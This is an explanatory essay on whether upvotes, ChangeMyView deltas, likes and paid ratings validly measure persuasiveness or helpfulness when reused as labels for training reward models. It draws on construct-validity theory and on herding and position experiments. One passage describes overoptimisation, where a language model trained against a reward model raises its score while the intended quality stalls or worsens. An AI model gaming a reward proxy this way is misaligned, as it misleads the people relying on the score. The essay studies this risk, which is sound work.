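# Do upvotes, likes and ratings measure what AI evaluations say they measure?

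## What are crowd approval signals, and what are they taken to measure?

A crowd approval signal is a vote, like, reaction or rating by which people express approval of a text. Websites collect these signals, often to decide what to show first, and AI researchers reuse them as labels. For example, they label highly upvoted arguments as persuasive and answers with a thumbs-up as helpful. *Changing Views* (2019), a paper on modelling persuasion, describes the score that Reddit users give a comment as "denoting its argumentation quality". Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how the score is used. A label can be good enough for describing existing comments but still be a poor target for a model that writes new ones.

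Reddit's ChangeMyView forum shows the problem well because a single comment there can carry several labels. Users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. One poster held that drivers should be free to choose their own speed as long as they aren't reckless. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) prints two of the replies. In one (the courts reply), the commenter asks who decides what counts as reckless, and how insurers and courts would assign fault after a crash. In the other (the traffic reply), the commenter has the poster imagine every passing driver choosing their own speed, and argues that speed limits protect people by letting them know what to expect from the cars around them. The poster marked the traffic reply with a delta, the symbol users give to a comment that changed their view.

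The same reply also had karma (upvotes minus downvotes), and a researcher could have paid strangers to rate it. Suppose the traffic reply had 12 karma and the courts reply 41, and that paid raters scored them 3.4 and 3.9 out of 5 for persuasiveness. These four numbers are invented, but the delta is real. A dataset built from karma or ratings would list the courts reply as more persuasive, while one built from deltas would list the traffic reply.

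Persuasiveness is the construct here, meaning the property the researcher claims to measure. Karma and the paid score are proxies, observable quantities that stand in for it. A direct outcome measure records the effect itself, for example by comparing what the poster believed before and after reading. The delta comes close because it is the poster's own report of a changed view, but it is coarse. *Change My View?* (2026) distinguishes between full reversals, modified views and mere concessions that the other side has a point, and notes that a yes-or-no mark from one person almost certainly misses smaller shifts.

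The meaning of a delta also depends on who may give one. Under the forum's rules, quoted in The Next Web (2019), any user whose view changed should award one, but Tan and colleagues count only deltas from the original poster. The persuasion rate also depends on the denominator. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) covers 5.8 million replies and counter-replies, of which roughly 1% carry a delta. Tan and colleagues found that the poster's view changed in about 30% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers. Both figures are correct, but neither is the only possible persuasion rate for ChangeMyView comments.

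### Who judges, and on what question

Signals that end up in the same column of a dataset can come from quite different acts.

| Signal | Who judges | Question | Who decides whether to respond | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit upvote or downvote | Mostly bystanders | None stated | The reader | Absolute |
| ChangeMyView delta | The original poster, sometimes a bystander | Did this comment change your view? | The reader, under a forum rule | Absolute |
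| Like on a social network | Mostly bystanders | None stated | The reader | Absolute |
| Thumbs up or down on a chatbot's answer | The user who asked | Was this a good answer? | The user | Absolute |
| Choice between two chatbot answers | The user who asked | Which is better? | The user | Comparative |
| Paid rating | A paid rater | Whatever the researcher writes | The researcher | Absolute |
| Paid comparison | A paid rater | Which is better on the stated quality? | The researcher | Comparative |

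Who gives the approval matters most when it is taken to measure persuasion. A bystander who already supports speed limits can approve of the traffic reply but cannot be persuaded by it, because they already agree. Approval is a closer measure of helpfulness, since the person who presses the thumbs-up button on a chatbot's answer is usually the person the answer was for. But users tend to press it right after reading, before they have run the code or filed the form.

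According to *What Is Reddit?*, an upvote indicates that the user likes the content or at least thinks others should see it. These are different judgments, since a reader can think an argument is worth seeing because it is outrageous. A user can make either judgment without having changed their mind.

Most people who read a comment never vote on it, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Paying raters removes that problem, because the researcher decides who judges what, but paid raters have no stake in the matter. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert lists as open questions whether labels made at work apply to end users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

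The form of the judgement also determines what information is kept. A Reddit comment with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8, and so does one with 108 upvotes and 100 downvotes, though voters were almost evenly split on the second. Comparison scales differ in whether they allow ties. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, like the one the public model-comparison site LMArena uses, with the eight-point scale behind early versions of Anthropic's Claude. The eight-point scale had no tie, so a rater with no preference still had to record one.

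### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem with tests for traits, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains when a test needs more than a correlation with some outcome. In its hypothetical example, test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, they need evidence that distinguishes this from other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Together, these results support the tester's claim. Construct validity is the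 degree to which such evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct, in this case proneness to anxiety.

The same distinction applies to votes. If a forum's operators forecast next week's upvotes, they can check the forecast against the actual count, and no question of construct validity arises. The question arises when someone treats upvotes as a measure of how persuasive a post is.

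Convergent evidence is agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct. The traffic reply would have it if paid raters, the delta and a before-and-after survey of fresh readers all placed it above the courts reply, and if the three methods also agreed on thousands of other pairs. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insisted that the methods be independent, since two similar procedures can agree because they share a flaw. Karma and deltas are not fully independent. Tan and colleagues note that upvotes affect the order of replies, so votes may influence which arguments the poster reads first.

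Discriminant evidence shows that the score is not measuring something else, such as length. Tan and colleagues paired winning replies with losing replies in similar words and found that word count alone predicted the winner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A rater who favoured longer comments would therefore agree with the deltas more often than chance, and might pick the traffic reply for that reason. A link with length doesn't invalidate a measure, because a longer reply can contain more reasons, but a researcher would still want the raters' preference to hold among replies of equal length.

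Ratings have done poorly on this test. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty and other traits through both peer ratings and a word-association test. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other, but peer ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with the word test's honesty score. The word test was not very reliable, which explains some of the gap, but the ratings seem to have mostly reflected whether the children's peers thought well of them. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it could also occur when one person scores a comment for clarity, accuracy and persuasiveness in one sitting.

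Predictive evidence links the score to something outside it. If a high rating for the traffic reply means the reply is persuasive, new readers who oppose speed limits should change their views more after reading it than after reading the courts reply, and the original poster should still hold the new view a month later.

None of this requires a perfect criterion at the start. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first trusted the Binet intelligence scale because its scores tended to agree with schoolteachers' judgements, and later trusted the scale more than the teachers. The delta could likewise serve as a fallible first check until better measures replace it.

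Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not the test itself. On that view, karma can be valid only as a measure of something in particular. It may be a good measure of what a forum's voters want to see and a bad measure of persuasion. Messick named two ways an interpretation can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the measure is too narrow, as when a delta leaves out everyone but the poster. In construct-irrelevant variance, the score changes for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a comment collects votes for a joke. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity, which matters a good deal when the score is used for training.

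### Into machine learning

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this framework to machine learning. They argued that computer scientists tend to conflate a construct with its operationalisation, the quantity that stands in for it, and so overlook the gap between the two, where harm arises. They proposed checking seven aspects of construct validity: convergent validity, discriminant validity, predictive validity, face validity (whether the scores look plausible), content validity (whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else), hypothesis validity (whether the scores match theoretical predictions) and the consequences of use.

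Their clearest example comes from American healthcare, where hospitals used models to pick patients for extra care. Many of those models used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need, but cost also reflects access to care. Black patients had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. The model could still predict costs well. Out-of-sample accuracy, the usual test in machine learning, could not expose the fault because the model was being tested on how well it predicted the proxy. Similarly, a model's accuracy at predicting upvotes on unseen comments cannot show whether upvotes are a good proxy.

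More data does not fix this either. The average of many readings from an unbiased ruler converges on a person's true height, but the average of heights reported on dating sites, where men exaggerate more than women, converges on the wrong number. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models used as judges, makes the same distinction, treating random error as a matter of reliability and systematic error as a matter of validity. Ten thousand votes measure very reliably what voters approve of, but adding votes does not make approval a valid measure of something else.

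In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmark papers from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", were prominent among these. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting those that only suggested their design better captured what users want. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), on the evaluation of AI agents, also argues that construct validity has had little attention in practice.

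Researchers have tried to get past the flaws of single benchmarks by extracting the common factors behind many of them, as psychologists do with intelligence tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. Scores across dozens of benchmarks can therefore agree without measuring the intended ability. The same could happen with upvotes, likes and ratings if all of them respond to, say, confidence of tone. Most benchmarks have an answer key, and only 13.0% of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed used human ratings at all. A vote on an argument can't be checked against an answer key, so it needs stronger evidence of validity.

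### From votes to training labels

Lambert writes that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer to check against. The usual unit is the preference pair, which is two texts that answer the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". A paid rater can produce a pair by comparing two answers. A researcher can also make one from existing votes by taking two replies to the same post and marking the one with more karma as chosen. The pair usually records only which text was preferred, so a lead of 1 vote is treated the same as a lead of 1,000. In the example above, the courts reply would be the chosen text if the pair were based on the fictional karma, but the traffic reply would be chosen if it were based on the real delta.

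A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns many such pairs into scores. Each text gets a number r, and the probability that a judge prefers text A to text B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose 100 people compare the traffic reply (A) with the courts reply (B), and 73 prefer the traffic reply. Equal scores would predict an even split, while a gap of 1 predicts 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. The fitted scores could therefore be 1 and 0, or 11 and 10, because only the gap matters. If a third reply beats the traffic reply by the same 73 to 27, it scores 2 points above the courts reply. The formula then predicts that it would beat the courts reply 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. That prediction assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. Lambert notes that real preferences can be circular, and that they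 shift with framing and context.

Suppose also that 50 of the 100 judges considered persuasiveness and split 25 to 25, while the other 50 chose the reply that was easier to read and favoured the traffic reply 48 to 2. The total is still 73 to 27 and the gap is still 1, even though the judges who considered persuasiveness favoured neither reply overall. The fitted scores would be the same if all 100 judges had considered persuasiveness and split 73 to 27.

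A reward model extends the method to texts that nobody has compared. It is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a text and outputs r, and developers adjust it until its scores give high probability to the recorded choices. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the standard recipe, in which developers train the reward model on pairwise preferences from many crowdworkers, then train the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Developers often grade a reward model by how well it predicts human choices. Lambert calls that accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because it measures agreement with votes that are themselves a stand-in for something else.

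One assumption Lambert and colleagues draw from this history is that a higher reward score corresponds to better behaviour. That might well hold for the two speed-limit replies. But training pushes the language model towards whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything the judges saw. On such text, the score can keep rising while the construct stalls or gets worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

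## What raises a vote count besides the content?

A comment's score depends on how many people see it, how many of them vote, and how those votes split. The text affects all three, but so do the comment's place on the page, the time of posting, the votes already shown, the author's name and the audience's opinions. To measure the effects of these other factors, researchers look for cases where the factors vary but the text stays the same.

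### Position and timing

Suppose the courts reply from the speed limits example is posted first on a forum that sorts replies by score, and 4% of the people who read it upvote it. Readers like the traffic reply better, and 8% of them upvote it. Nobody downvotes either reply. In the first hour, 300 people read the courts reply and 12 upvote it. The traffic reply then arrives with no votes, so it appears underneath. Over the rest of the day, 725 people read the top reply and only 150 read the second. The courts reply gains another 29 votes and finishes on 41, while the traffic reply finishes on 12. If the traffic reply had held the top place for the rest of the day instead, it would have won by 58 to 18. The readers in this example ignore earlier votes, so the courts reply wins only because it was posted first and the forum sorts by score.

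Something similar happens on Hacker News, a link-sharing site for programmers where few users look at the second page. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, picked out articles that entered the site's main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes and within 30 minutes of submission. Each article's starting page depended on the scores and ages of the other articles in the ranking at the time. Those that started on the first page ended with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

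Reddit users often post the same picture several times, so researchers can compare votes on identical content. In *What's in a name?*, Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) collected 132,307 submissions of 16,736 images. One of them, a picture of Abraham Lincoln and a bear, was submitted 25 times under various titles and in various communities. It first did well on the fifth attempt and had its first big success on the tenth. Four of the submissions had some version of the title "Merica!", and only the second of those became popular. Across the dataset, scores varied with the community, the hour of the day and how recently the image had last appeared. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) cites a similar finding by Gilbert about links, that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular ones the first time someone submitted them.

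### Earlier votes

Readers can usually see a comment's score before they vote, and the score may influence their vote. Observation alone can't show whether it does, because a comment with a high score may keep getting votes just because it is good. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor therefore assigned the first vote at random. Their five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit covered 101,281 comments, as MIT News reported in 2013. They gave 4,049 new comments a fake upvote and 1,942 a fake downvote, according to a news report reprinted by Observatório da Imprensa, and left the rest alone.

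The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had a fake upvote, and comments with one ended with scores 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from users who seemed to be correcting them, and the two effects cancelled out. The herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news, so using votes to compare political arguments is especially risky.

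An extra vote could affect later votes by changing readers' opinions, bringing in different voters, or moving the comment up the page. Movement up the page is an unlikely explanation because the site listed comments by recency, according to Glenski and Weninger (2016) in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. The fake votes increased turnout, according to Taylor (2013) in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, but the team found little sign that they drew in a different type of voter. Within groups of similar users, the proportion of upvotes changed, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

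On Reddit, votes affect where posts and comments appear. Glenski and Weninger randomly upvoted, downvoted or left alone 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Four days later, they recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes.

| Experiment | Effect of one fake upvote on the average final score | Effect of one fake downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, comments | +25% | No clear effect |
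| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger, Reddit comments | No significant gain | −37% |

The two experiments found different effects on comments for both early upvotes and early downvotes. Glenski and Weninger suggest that the difference comes from how the sites work. Reddit shows only the top 200 comments in a discussion by default, so one early downvote may be enough to hide a comment in a long thread from anyone who might have offset it with an upvote. They also attribute the gain for posts mostly to visibility. A few enormous scores dominate these averages, which makes them unstable. The evidence that early votes matter is strong, but an estimate of the effect's size on one site can't be applied to another.

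Small early differences in votes can grow over many rounds of voting. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight parallel "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and zero downloads. The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads among participants who saw no counts.

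Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds, where participants saw download counts, than among participants who saw no counts. Which songs became hits also varied between worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. The songs appeared in random positions in the first experiment, and the site sorted them by downloads in the second. The popular songs' share of downloads and the differences between worlds were both larger in the second experiment.

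Stoddard describes a later analysis of the same data by Krumme and others, which found that the counts influenced which songs people listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The counts in the music market therefore seem to have directed attention, while the fake votes on comments also changed opinions. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the songs' true popularity rankings for 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

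Because sites usually put popular items first, the effect of a visible count is hard to separate from the effect of position. *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (2014) describes an experiment in which paid online workers saw stories with vote counts, in some runs in the same order for everyone. A control group saw no counts, and each person in it saw the stories in a new random order. According to *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019), this work found that social signals mattered about half as much as position and content.

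### Authors and audiences

A well-known commenter might collect votes because of their name or because they write good comments. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) tested this by randomly hiding commenters' names on a social news site for 89 weeks, during which more than 6,400 people viewed nearly 350,000 comments. With names hidden, the link between a commenter's reputation and upvotes had a strength of 0.424, and showing the name added 0.163. The name therefore accounted for 0.163/(0.163 + 0.424), or 28%, of the total. *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media* (Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit, 2024), which set out this calculation, reran the analysis and got 26%. For downvotes, the name accounted for about 60%.

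Most of the upvote advantage thus remained when viewers couldn't see who had written the comment, which supports using votes as a measure of content. Reputation also seems to matter little in many Reddit discussions. In *Talking to the crowd*, Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) gave each user a reputation score based on how many highly upvoted comments they had written. The participant with the best reputation wrote the top comment in only 0.3% of discussions in a politics community and 9.3% in AskScience, where expertise matters more.

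Votes can also depend on the audience's existing opinions, which are harder to remove than a name. In *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues (2009) studied helpfulness votes on Amazon book reviews. They found 8,313 pairs of nearly identical reviews under different products. For example, one complaint about headaches appeared under a Chinese course, where 26 of 30 voters found it helpful, and under a Korean one, where 7 of 11 did. That pair has too few votes to support a conclusion, but across the pairs whose copies differed in how far their star ratings were from the product's average, the copy closer to the average usually had the higher share of helpful votes.

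When a product divided opinion, reviews with ratings above or below the average did better than reviews at the average. One would expect this if voters favoured reviews they agreed with, since an audience split into two camps has few people in the middle. This finding counts against the alternative explanation, that the average rating is correct and reviews that depart from it really are less helpful.

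Political forums may reward agreement in the same way. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (Efstratiou, 2024) compared members of four partisan Reddit communities who also took part in ChangeMyView with similarly active members who did not. In their home communities, the ChangeMyView participants' comments scored lower on average, by between 2.5% in r/Conservative, where most of the tests found no significant difference, and 19% in r/SandersForPresident. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily. The ChangeMyView participants also used less hostile and more advanced language, so the study can't show that voters were punishing open-mindedness.

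Few users vote. Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb that about 90% of social media users only read, which leaves the other 10% to decide what everyone sees. Organised groups can exploit this by voting together, a problem that also affects public rankings of AI models. In the communities that Jaech and colleagues studied, slightly more than half of comments had a score of exactly 1, the score each comment starts with. This usually means that nobody voted, so it is poor evidence that readers disliked the comment.

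### How much of the score is content?

Stoddard makes the most favourable case for votes. He defined an article's quality as the score it would receive if the site showed every article to the same number of users, without visible scores or other social signals. To estimate this, he recorded votes and positions on Hacker News and several Reddit communities every ten minutes for about two weeks. His model for the expected number of votes in each interval was:

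expected votes = exp(p + q + a × age + b × log S)

Here p is the effect of the article's position, q is its quality, age is the time since submission and S is its current score. The terms add inside the exponential, so their effects multiply. A position that doubles the votes for a weak article also doubles them for a strong one. An article moves through several positions over time, which lets the model separate p from q.

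Stoddard tested the method on the music experiment, where the answer was known. Using only data from the eight worlds with visible counts, the model predicted relative downloads in the group without visible counts very well but underestimated the totals. On the real sites, the rank correlation between estimated quality and actual score was 0.80 for Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the Reddit communities. Mediocre articles rarely reached the top, and high-quality ones rarely ended with low scores. Lakkaraju and colleagues likewise concluded that good content "speaks for itself" and that a good title has only a secondary effect.

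These correlations leave out the articles that nobody noticed. Users submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, and only 1,500 made it into the main ranking. The quality estimates and the scores also come from the same votes, which probably raises the correlations. More fundamentally, quality here means how well an article would do in a fair vote, and the most accurate or persuasive article might not win one.

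A simpler way to control for timing is to compare only comments that arrived close together. Jaech and colleagues trained a model to pick the comment that ended with the most karma from ten consecutive comments in the same discussion. In AskScience, random guessing would be right 15.9% of the time, counting ties. A model given only the timing of the comments and the structure of replies was right 21.8% of the time, and adding features of the text and author raised this to 25.3%. In WorldNews, the same additions lowered accuracy from 24.5% to 23.3%. Timing and reply structure were useful predictors even within these short windows, so the method probably reduces the advantage of early comments without removing it. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which turns Reddit votes into preference pairs, also has a timing rule.

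The small contribution of the text may reflect the limits of 2015 language tools more than how people vote. *Learning Latent Local Conversation Modes for Predicting Community Endorsement in Online Discussions* (Fang, Cheng and Ostendorf, 2016) used a neural network to sort comments from three communities into eight levels of karma. The network scored between 47.0 and 51.0 on a 100-point accuracy measure without the text, and between 48.7 and 53.1 with it. But its other inputs included the number of replies to each comment, and a popular comment attracts replies because people see it. The result shows that votes and replies are correlated, but not how much the text contributed to both.

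### Noise and bias

Some of the variation in votes is random noise. Suppose the forum could repeat the day of the speed-limit discussion with new readers from the same audience and the replies in the same positions. A count of n independent votes typically varies by about the square root of n, so the courts reply would usually score between 35 and 47, and the traffic reply between 9 and 15. With ten times as many readers, the expected scores would be 410 and 120, and the typical variation for the courts reply would fall from 16% of its score to 5%.

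The courts reply would still have more than three times as many votes as the traffic reply, even though its readers were half as likely to upvote it. Dividing each score by the number of readers would remove this systematic bias in the example, giving 4% for the courts reply and 8% for the traffic reply. But public vote data generally lacks view counts, which is why Stoddard had to estimate the effect of position.

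Herding adds a different kind of luck. Because earlier votes influence later ones, an accidental early lead can persist however many people vote afterwards. Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants could not remove this unpredictability. Averaging results across many separate groups would reduce it, but a real discussion happens only once.

Luck matters less, however, across the many discussions in a training dataset. If an early lead has nothing to do with the text, it will favour one style of comment in some preference pairs and the opposite style in others, and a reward model trained on enough pairs will learn no preference for either. Agreement with the audience does not average out in this way, because it shows in the text. If a forum's voters favour comments that share their politics, the chosen comments will tend to express those politics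 across thousands of pairs, and the reward model will learn to score such comments higher. If early comments read much like late ones, the advantage of posting early only adds noise to the labels, but if early comments tend to be shorter, the model will learn to favour short comments.

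## Do upvoted arguments change minds?

On ChangeMyView, readers can vote on a comment and the poster can award it a delta for changing their view, so researchers can compare the two. Nearly all highly upvoted comments earn no delta, though they earn them more often than other comments do. Timing and reputation probably explain some of that link. Deltas are also an imperfect measure of whether the poster's view changed.

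### Two choices of label

In 2016, two research teams studied persuasion on the forum using different labels. Tan and colleagues used deltas, because the person whose view is in question gives each delta to a particular comment. They paired replies that earned a delta with replies to the same post that didn't, using 3,456 pairs to train a model and 807 to test it. They took pairs only from discussions in which the poster was still commenting after at least three arguments had failed, because a missing delta means little if the poster never saw the reply.

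The deltas were partly predictable from the text. A model that compared each reply's wording with the original post picked the winner in 65.1% of the test pairs, while a model that used only the words in the reply did so in 59.6%. Winning replies shared a smaller proportion of content words with the post, included more links and used calmer language. Tan and colleagues don't claim that any of these features caused the change of view.

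Wei, Liu and Li (2016), in *Is This Post Persuasive?*, measured persuasiveness by karma rather than deltas. They studied 1,785 discussions with more than 100 comments each, and only 2,056 of the 374,472 comments (0.5%) had a delta, which left few examples to learn from. They also argued that a comment can be persuasive without winning a delta, because it may happen to change nobody's mind.

The second argument is right about deltas. Suppose the traffic reply from the speed limits example would change the minds of 20% of people who hold the poster's view. That would make it unusually persuasive, yet four out of five posters would give it no delta. But this doesn't make votes a better measure. Wei and colleagues assumed that users vote to indicate which replies are more persuasive, but Reddit doesn't ask voters to judge persuasiveness. Voters also seem to consider what their community thinks.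 *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) reports a survey in which Reddit users were less likely to upvote comments that went against the community's view, even when they agreed with them.

A third option is to use karma as a label for an argument's quality and deltas as a label for its persuasiveness. In *Changing Views*, Dutta, Das and Chakraborty trained one model to predict both, with errors on karma counting about a third as much as errors on deltas. They reasoned that an outsider can judge an argument's quality, but only the person it is addressed to can decide whether it persuaded them. This is easier to defend than treating karma as a measure of persuasiveness, although it still assumes that voters reward good arguments. In their data, a comment's karma had little relation to its number of claims and only a weak relation to its number of premises.

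### How often upvoted comments earn deltas

Wei and colleagues found that 78.7% of the comments with a delta had more karma than the median comment in the same discussion. If karma and deltas were unrelated, the figure would be about 50% or a little less, so they concluded that the two are correlated.

That percentage describes the karma of comments that won a delta. A researcher who uses karma as a label needs to know how often high-karma comments won a delta. The paper doesn't report this, but its other figures allow an estimate. Deltas appeared in 886 of the discussions. If those discussions were of average length (about 210 comments), they contained roughly 185,900 comments, half of them with karma above the median.

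| Comments in the 886 discussions | Estimated number | With a delta | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above-median karma | 92,900 | 1,618 | 1.7% |
| All others | 92,900 | 438 | 0.5% |

Comments in the upper half were therefore about 3.7 times as likely to have a delta. If the discussions with deltas were longer than average, both rates would be lower, but the ratio would stay the same.

The even split is only approximate because so many comments are tied. About 42% of comments had karma of exactly 1, and about 15% had less. If every discussion followed that pattern, the median would be 1 and only 43% of comments would be above it. The rates would be 2.0% above the median and 0.4% at or below it.

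On either assumption, about 98% of the comments with above-median karma earned no delta, the sign that a comment changed someone's mind. Comments with high karma are more likely to earn a delta, but high karma is poor evidence that a particular comment did.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how well karma would work as a source of preference pairs. Suppose a researcher pairs each delta comment with a random comment from the same discussion that has no delta. With an even split, the delta comment is in the upper half and the other in the lower half in 39% of pairs, and the reverse in 11%. In the other 50%, both comments are in the same half, and the published figures don't show which has more karma. If those pairs divide evenly, the delta comment has more karma in 64% of all pairs. With the split that allows for ties, the figure is 68%.

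Even this result may overstate how well karma tracks persuasion, because many of the random comments were not attempts to persuade the poster. The dataset includes replies to other replies, which often appear deep in a discussion where few people vote. A fairer test would compare only direct replies to the post, as Tan and colleagues did for their pairs.

### Shared causes

Early comments tend to get more karma and more deltas. In Wei and colleagues' data, comments that arrived after the first 30 averaged less than 1 karma. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Early arrival also helped people who were challenging a view on the forum for the first time, so experienced users arriving earlier probably doesn't explain the whole advantage.

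Timing could therefore link karma to deltas even if voters ignored persuasiveness. Suppose the earlier half of the comments earns deltas at three times the rate of the later half. Suppose also that 80% of the earlier comments have above-median karma, compared with 20% of the later ones. Above-median comments would then earn deltas 1.9 times as often as the rest from timing alone. The percentages are invented for illustration, but an effect of that size would account for a good part of the 3.7-fold gap.

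However, timing doesn't explain much of which of two similar replies wins. Tan and colleagues' model picked the winner in only 54.3% of their training pairs when it used just the order of arrival. A researcher could test karma with the same kind of matching, by checking whether the reply with more votes won the delta among pairs posted close together.

Wei and colleagues measured an author's reputation by the number of deltas they had received, and found that comments with more karma tended to come from authors with more deltas. This could be evidence that karma reflects persuasiveness, since people who have often changed minds probably write persuasive comments. But the forum displays each user's delta count beside their name, so voters might also be responding to the count.

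A delta may itself attract votes. When a poster awards one, a bot confirms it in the discussion, and some later readers may upvote the comment because they know it worked. Wei and colleagues used final karma scores, which include any votes cast after the award. To rule out this effect, a researcher would need the score at the moment the poster gave the delta.

Wei and colleagues' attempt to predict karma also shows how much karma depends on circumstances. They trained models to rank the first ten comments in each discussion by final karma, then graded each model's top choice from 0 to 1.

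| Information used | Score for the top choice |
|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.258 |
| Length, punctuation and similar features | 0.372 |
| Author's past deltas | 0.382 |
| Order of arrival | 0.460 |
| Features of the argument | 0.475 |
| All of these, plus the pattern of replies | 0.521 |

The argument features included connecting words such as "because" and measures of how relevant and original a comment was. A model using these features did only slightly better than one using just order of arrival, which gives some support to the idea that voters respond to arguments. The researchers acknowledged that their tools for detecting arguments were imperfect, so better ones might widen the gap.

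### Agreement between averages

A much larger comparison seems to support karma more strongly. In *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, Na and DeDeo grouped 1,506 words and two-word phrases by how often they occurred together, which produced six patterns of argument. For comments dominated by one pattern, they calculated how that pattern changed the chance of a delta and the average score. Overall, 1.35% of comments had a delta and the average score was 2.84.

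| Pattern | Typical phrase | Change in chance of a delta | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and presumption | "completely irrelevant" | −19.4% | −0.10 |
| Definitions and clarity | "distinction between" | −18.5% | −0.14 |
| Deduction and certainty | "objectively true" | −20.2% | −0.24 |
| Causation and examples | "mainly because" | +23.0% | +0.19 |
| Induction and probability | "more likely" | +15.4% | −0.01 |
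| Personal and anecdotal | "personal anecdote" | +19.7% | +0.29 |

The percentages are relative to the overall rate. For instance, arguments about causes and examples raised the chance of a delta from 1.35% to about 1.66%.

The two columns of changes have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Na and DeDeo also split the forum's discussions into nine topics, such as school and education. Counting each pattern separately in each topic gives 54 pairs of figures, with a correlation of about 0.84. The kinds of argument that win deltas therefore tend to win votes too, across a wide range of subjects.

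Induction is the exception, because comments that argued from probabilities and typical cases were 15.4% more likely to earn a delta but gained no extra votes. Training a model on karma would not teach it to prefer such arguments, although they appear to be among the more persuasive ones. With only six patterns, one exception matters, and the overall correlation of 0.89 is also imprecise, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.99.

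How well votes match persuasion also depends on who is voting. Na and DeDeo repeated the vote analysis on LessWrong, a discussion site whose users often write about rationality and artificial intelligence. Personal arguments did best there as well, gaining 0.54 points, but inductive arguments lost 0.37 points. The correlation between LessWrong's vote changes and ChangeMyView's delta changes is only 0.37. LessWrong has no deltas to check its votes against, so its readers may in fact find inductive arguments less convincing. Either way, a researcher could not assume that a model trained on LessWrong votes would learn what persuades people on ChangeMyView.

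Even a perfect correlation between these averages would not validate karma as a label for single comments. Across all comments, the covariance between karma and deltas (the extent to which they rise and fall together) has two parts:

total covariance = covariance between the pattern averages + average covariance within patterns

The correlation of 0.89 concerns only the first part. A preference pair often contains two comments with the same pattern, and only the second part matters for those pairs.

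Suppose that of 20,000 personal comments, 55% have high karma and 1.6% earn a delta, and that of 20,000 comments about relevance, 45% have high karma and 1.1% earn a delta. Suppose also that within each pattern, high-karma and low-karma comments earn deltas at the same rate. Personal comments have the higher average on both measures, so the two measures rank the patterns the same way. But the 20,000 high-karma comments earn 275 deltas in total and the 20,000 low-karma comments earn 265, so knowing a comment's karma would help very little in predicting whether it earned a delta.

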